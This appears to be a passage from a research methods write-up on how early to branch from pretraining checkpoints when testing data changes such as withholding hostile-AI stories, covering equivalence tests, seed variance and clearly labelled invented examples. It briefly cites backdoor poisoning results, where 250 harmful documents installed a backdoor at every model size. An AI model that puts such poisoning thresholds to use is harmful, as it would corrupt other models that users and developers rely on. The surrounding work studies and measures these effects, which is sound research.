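No published study seems to have tested the same data change both from scratch and from several early released checkpoints, with every run continued to the end of training. Researchers therefore can't look up how early a branch has to start. For a particular data change, they can run this experiment on a model small enough to train many times, then branch the large model no later than the latest small-model branch that matched training from scratch.

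### A series of branch points on a small model

1. Train the small model on the original text to the end, saving the weights and optimizer state at *f* = 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. This run is the control.
2. Train it on the altered text from step 0, starting from the same initial weights.
3. Restart from each saved state and train to the end on the altered text.
4. Repeat all of this with several seeds, each with its own initial weights and data order.
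5. Plot the effect against *f*, and find the largest *f* whose effect is close enough to the effect at *f* = 0.

The control run saves its own optimizer states, so it doesn't matter which ones the developers published. Each seed takes about as much compute as 6.1 full runs of the small model. If that model has a fortieth of the large model's parameters and is trained on the same number of tokens, five seeds take about three-quarters of the compute of one full run of the large model. With a tenth of the parameters, they take as much as three full runs, which is more than the two runs needed to train the large model from scratch with and without the change. A series on a small model of that size is worth running only if several later experiments can use the answer.

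All runs need the same planned length and learning-rate schedule. In *EvoLM* (2025), checkpoints from 20 and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run did worse than models trained for only 20 and 40 billion tokens in total, because the longer run's learning rate had not yet fallen.

Scoring only one checkpoint per run is also risky. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training on an artificial language first helps a model learn grammar. For one 500M model, the gain was 2.93 points at step 10,000 but −0.28 points when averaged over six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000. Averaging each run's last few checkpoints takes no extra training.

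### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes that two effects are equal and checks for evidence against that. A small, noisy experiment rarely produces any, so "no significant difference" is little reason to think a branch was early enough. An equivalence test instead assumes that the branch is off by at least some margin Δ, which the data must rule out.

For each seed, the researcher calculates the error from branching late:

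*D*(*f*) = *E*(*f*, *h*) − *E*(0, *h*)

If *D* has mean *D̄* and standard deviation *s* across *n* seeds, its 90 percent interval is

*D̄* ± *t* · *s* / √*n*

where *t* is 2.13 for five seeds and 1.80 for twelve. The branch passes if the whole interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one against each end of the margin.

It's best to start with the smallest *f* and stop at the first failure. A researcher who tests every branch point and keeps the largest one that passes may pick one that passed by luck.

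The margin should be the smallest error that would change the conclusion, and the researcher has to choose it before seeing any results. Speck and Shepard similarly fixed the comparison, metric and statistical test for their 32 runs before any of the runs that would decide the result existed. They later reinterpreted the comparison, and said so, but did not change the registered test.

The margin also has to be smaller than the from-scratch effect. If training from scratch raises hostility by 1 point and the margin is 2 points, a branch that lowers hostility by half a point could pass.

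If the true difference is zero, the number of seeds needed for an 80 percent chance of passing is roughly

*n* ≈ 8.6 · (*s* / Δ)²

plus one or two when *n* is small. When *s* is as large as the margin, that means about ten seeds. Few pretraining studies have that many. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repeats with independent seeds are uncommon in comparisons at its scale, and uses three for most of its own. One of its settings raised the prediction error with some seeds and lowered it with others. The study reports that its interval rules out an improvement larger than 0.0049 in one comparison, which is much more useful to a reader than "no difference".

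### An invented example

**All the numbers in this example are invented.** A researcher withholds stories about hostile AI from a small model, uses five seeds, and measures how often the model picks the hostile option. The margin is 2 percentage points.

| *f* | Effect (points) | *D̄* | *s* | 90% interval for *D* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.0 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | −9.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.9 to 1.3 | pass |
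| 0.05 | −9.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | −0.5 to 1.9 | pass |
| 0.10 | −8.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | −0.1 to 2.5 | undecided |
| 0.25 | −6.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 to 4.9 | fail |
| 0.50 | −2.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 6.1 to 9.9 | fail |

The latest acceptable branch point is *f* = 0.05. The branch at 0.10 fails because its interval includes errors above 2 points. The interval also includes zero, so an ordinary test would find no significant difference, which the researcher might wrongly take as a pass. With twelve seeds and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would run from 0.5 to 1.9. The branch would then pass because its difference from training from scratch, though statistically significant, is small enough not to matter.

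In another invented case, the researcher adds hostile-AI stories and tests the models after post-training. When the models are trained from scratch, the stories lower hostility by 6 points, perhaps because post-training corrects a model more easily when it has learned a lot about bad behavior. The effects at the five branch points are −5.7, −5.1, −3.4, +0.4 and +4.8. A researcher who tried only *f* = 0.25 would conclude that the stories do nothing, and one who tried only *f* = 0.5 would conclude that they increase hostility. If *s* is 1.1 points throughout, *f* = 0.05 passes narrowly and 0.10 fails. The plot is more useful than the pass mark here because it shows the effect shrinking toward zero well before it reaches it. Tice and colleagues found such a reversal with misaligned text, so it could happen in practice.

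### Separating timing from dose

A later branch also gets a smaller dose of altered text, which could shrink its effect even if timing made no difference. One way to run the series is to keep the rate of altered text constant after every branch point, so that timing and dose both contribute to the error. This version is the right one for choosing a branch point, because a real branch has the same two sources of error.

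The constant-rate series also gives a rough idea of how much dose explains. If every story had the same influence whenever the model read it, the effect would shrink in a straight line:

*E*(*f*, *h*) = *E*(0, *h*) · (1 − *f* / *h*)

In the first invented case, this predicts effects of −9.5 points at *f* = 0.05 and −5 at *f* = 0.5. The measured effects were −9.3 and −2.0. Dose therefore accounts for most of the lost effect at both branch points, 0.5 of the 0.7 points at the early one and 5 of the 8 points at the halfway one. The other 3 points at *f* = 0.5 suggest that the stories in the prefix had a more than proportional effect. The linear prediction is rough, because the effect of a dose may level off.

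The other version keeps the total amount of altered text constant and raises the rate at later branch points:

*c*(*f*) = *c*(0) · *h* / (*h* − *f*)

In the constant-total version, added stories that make up 1 percent of the text from step 0 would make up 2 percent after a branch at *f* = 0.5. This tests whether the same amount of text has more effect early or late. When the change removes text, runs that start the change earlier have to withhold only some of it, so the run from step 0 no longer shows the full from-scratch effect and can't be used to tell whether a branch was early enough.

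Doubling the rate to make up for a late start doesn't isolate timing perfectly either, because a high rate can work differently late in training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) varied the starting point, from 12 to 105 billion tokens, and the share of specialized text. For code, a mix with 80 percent specialized text gave the best result when it started early, but did worse than a 10 percent mix when it started late. Doubling the rate could therefore make the result worse.

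*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) compared introducing the same total amount of midtraining data abruptly and gradually, and found that the better option depended on when the learning rate fell. A result obtained with the total held constant is therefore safest to apply only to runs with the same learning rate schedule.

### Repeats from one branch point share a history

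Ten branches from one checkpoint share initial weights and early training text. If they agree, the result is repeatable from that checkpoint, but a checkpoint from another training run at *f* = 0.05 might respond differently.

Let τ be the standard deviation of the effect across independently trained prefixes, and σ the standard deviation among repeats from one prefix. With *m* prefixes and *r* repeats from each,

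standard error = √[τ² / *m* + σ² / (*m* · *r*)]

If τ is 2 points and σ is 1 point, the average of ten repeats from one prefix has a standard error of about 2.0, but estimating it from the spread among those repeats would give only 0.3. Using ten prefixes with one branch each reduces the standard error to 0.7 with the same number of branched runs, though training the extra prefixes takes compute.

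Nadkarni and colleagues ran three to five repeats from each OLMo 2 checkpoint, so their standard deviations include hardware noise but not τ. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), a different kind of study, gives an idea of how much this omission can matter. It scored many pairs of models, with each model appearing in several pairs. Intervals that allowed for the shared models were two to three times as wide as those that treated the pairs as independent.

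### How much seeds vary

PolyPythias, with ten runs at each of five sizes, is the best public resource for estimating τ. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. These were the same two 410M runs that had jumps in prediction error. If one in five 410M runs fails this way, a comparison between two independently seeded runs at that size would include at least one failed run 36 percent of the time. Ten runs are too few to estimate that rate reliably, and none of the forty smaller runs failed this way.

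Screening checkpoints beforehand probably won't catch a bad run. In the two outlier runs, statistics of the weights looked unusual long before the test scores fell, so a researcher could easily branch from one of these runs while its scores still looked normal. But when van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict final performance from these statistics, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to do so reliably.

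Agreement between seeds can also be misleading early in training. It peaked around step 1,000, at about 0.7 on the scale from chance to perfect, then fell to 0.5 by about step 10,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that immature models all fall back on the same wrong answers. A short-horizon experiment might therefore find little variation between seeds just because the models can't do the task yet.

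Gender bias scores varied a lot between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable tests more than to real differences in bias. Testing the same checkpoints on a second set of items would help tell the two apart. If the seeds keep the same ranking, the differences are probably real.

A researcher can also ask how much of the variation comes from the initial weights and how much from the data order. At the 160M size, PolyPythias includes variants that change only one of the two, and Nishida and colleagues used both kinds. If most of the variation comes from the data order, reshuffling the text after the branch point would capture some of it without training new prefixes.

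### The nearest published comparisons

Sobotka and colleagues came closest to a full series, with starting points from step 0 to the end of training, but each run lasted only 10,000 small steps, so the run from step 0 never produced a finished model. Souly and colleagues started no earlier than *f* = 0.24. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated their tests of whether experiments interfere with each other, starting about halfway through OLMo 2 1B's training, and found much the same pattern. Those tests were also short insertions.

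The best comparison with training from scratch is older and branches only from the end of training. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, with different seeds. They then trained each finished model for another 50,000 steps, or 2.5 percent of the original run, on a version of the training text in which other researchers had randomly swapped masculine and feminine pronouns. They also trained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text.

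The measure of bias was the correlation, across 60 jobs, between how strongly each model linked a job to one gender and the actual share of women and men in that job. A correlation of 0 means no bias of this kind.

| Models | Average bias correlation |
|---|---|
| original text | 0.42 |
| swapped pronouns at the end only | 0.26 |
| swapped pronouns from scratch | 0.19 |

The late start achieved about 70 percent of the from-scratch reduction. The remaining gap of 0.064 was not significant (*p* = 0.13), but this does not prove that the late start was good enough. Assuming roughly normal errors, the *p*-value implies a 90 percent interval for the gap of about −0.03 to 0.16. The from-scratch effect is 0.23, so the late start would fail an equivalence test even with a margin of half that effect.

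Most of the uncertainty came from the short list of jobs, so training more models would not have helped much. When Sellam and colleagues treated the 60 jobs as fixed and allowed only for variation between seeds, *p* fell to 0.005. By the same rough calculation, variation between seeds alone gives a standard error of about 0.03, compared with nearly 0.06 overall. Writing more test items is also far cheaper than training more models.

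The original models' correlations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds, so comparing one model of each kind could have given almost any result. This variation was less of a problem for the late-start models because each had a twin that was not trained on the swapped text. Comparing twins showed a clear reduction of 0.16 (*p* = 0.001). The from-scratch models had no twins. Their training task was also slightly different, with 20 hidden words per passage instead of up to 80, so the altered text may not explain the whole gap.

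### Carrying the threshold to a larger model

Suppose a 160M Pythia model passes at *f* = 0.05, after 15 billion tokens, and the real experiment will use OLMo 2 1B. The researcher could match any of three things:

- **Branch fraction.** At *f* = 0.05, OLMo 2 1B has read about 200 billion tokens. This keeps the same share of training ahead of the branch and roughly the same place in the learning-rate schedule.
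- **Tokens.** OLMo 2 1B reaches 15 billion tokens at *f* = 0.004. This keeps residual exposure the same if both corpora contain the same share of unwanted text.
- **Loss.** The researcher picks the checkpoint that predicts held-out text as well as the small model did at its threshold. This suits traits that a model can pick up only once it understands enough. The two models split text into tokens differently, so the comparison has to use loss per character.

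The backdoor experiments support counting exposures. In Souly and colleagues' from-scratch runs, 100 harmful documents had no clear effect, while 250 installed the backdoor at every model size, whatever their share of the text. If hostility worked the same way, a branch at *f* = 0.05 might be early enough in a small corpus, where 100 hostile stories come before the branch, but not in a corpus 20 times as large, where 2,000 do.

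PolyPythias can't show whether to match *f* or tokens, because all its models were trained on the same number of tokens, so matching one also matches the other. It does suggest that small models are a reasonable guide to when changes happen during training. Measures of how well the models represent grammar and meaning followed very similar paths at all five sizes, with average correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. Accuracy transferred less well, dropping between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M. The drop was largest in the smallest models, so a threshold from a 14M model could partly reflect a decline that larger models don't have.

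When it isn't clear what to match, the earliest of the three checkpoints is the safest choice, and it requires little extra training. Moving the OLMo branch from *f* = 0.05 to 0.004 adds less than 5 percent of a full run. The main release has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 10,000, so the researcher would have to rerun about the first 7,000 steps.

Running the series at two small sizes helps check whether the threshold changes with model size. If it falls from 0.10 at 70M to 0.05 at 410M, it may fall further in the large model. If the from-scratch effect is close to zero at both sizes, the series can't identify a threshold, because every branch will match a run that shows no effect.

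### Failures and what to do about them

Some failures are unrelated to timing. For example, *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) found that the released step-116,000 checkpoint of Pythia 1B is wrong and excluded every comparison that used it. The table lists the problems most likely to spoil a branched result.

| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
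| Faulty released checkpoint | its scores or weights don't fit those just before and after it | start from an earlier checkpoint and rerun the gap |
| Incomplete restart | the control leaves the published run soon after the branch point | replay an unaltered segment; restore the missing state |
| Unusual prefix | repeats agree with each other but not with branches from another seed | branch from several seeds |
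| Branch too late | the effect shrinks faster than the dose as *f* rises | branch earlier |
| Effect changes sign | branch points on either side of a crossing disagree | report the whole curve; branch well before the crossing |
| Small model can't show the effect | the from-scratch effect is near zero, so every branch passes | use a larger model or a more sensitive test |
| Too much noise | the interval includes both zero and the margin | add seeds or test items, whichever varies more |
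| Score depends on the checkpoint | the effect changes sign between neighboring checkpoints | average over the last several checkpoints |
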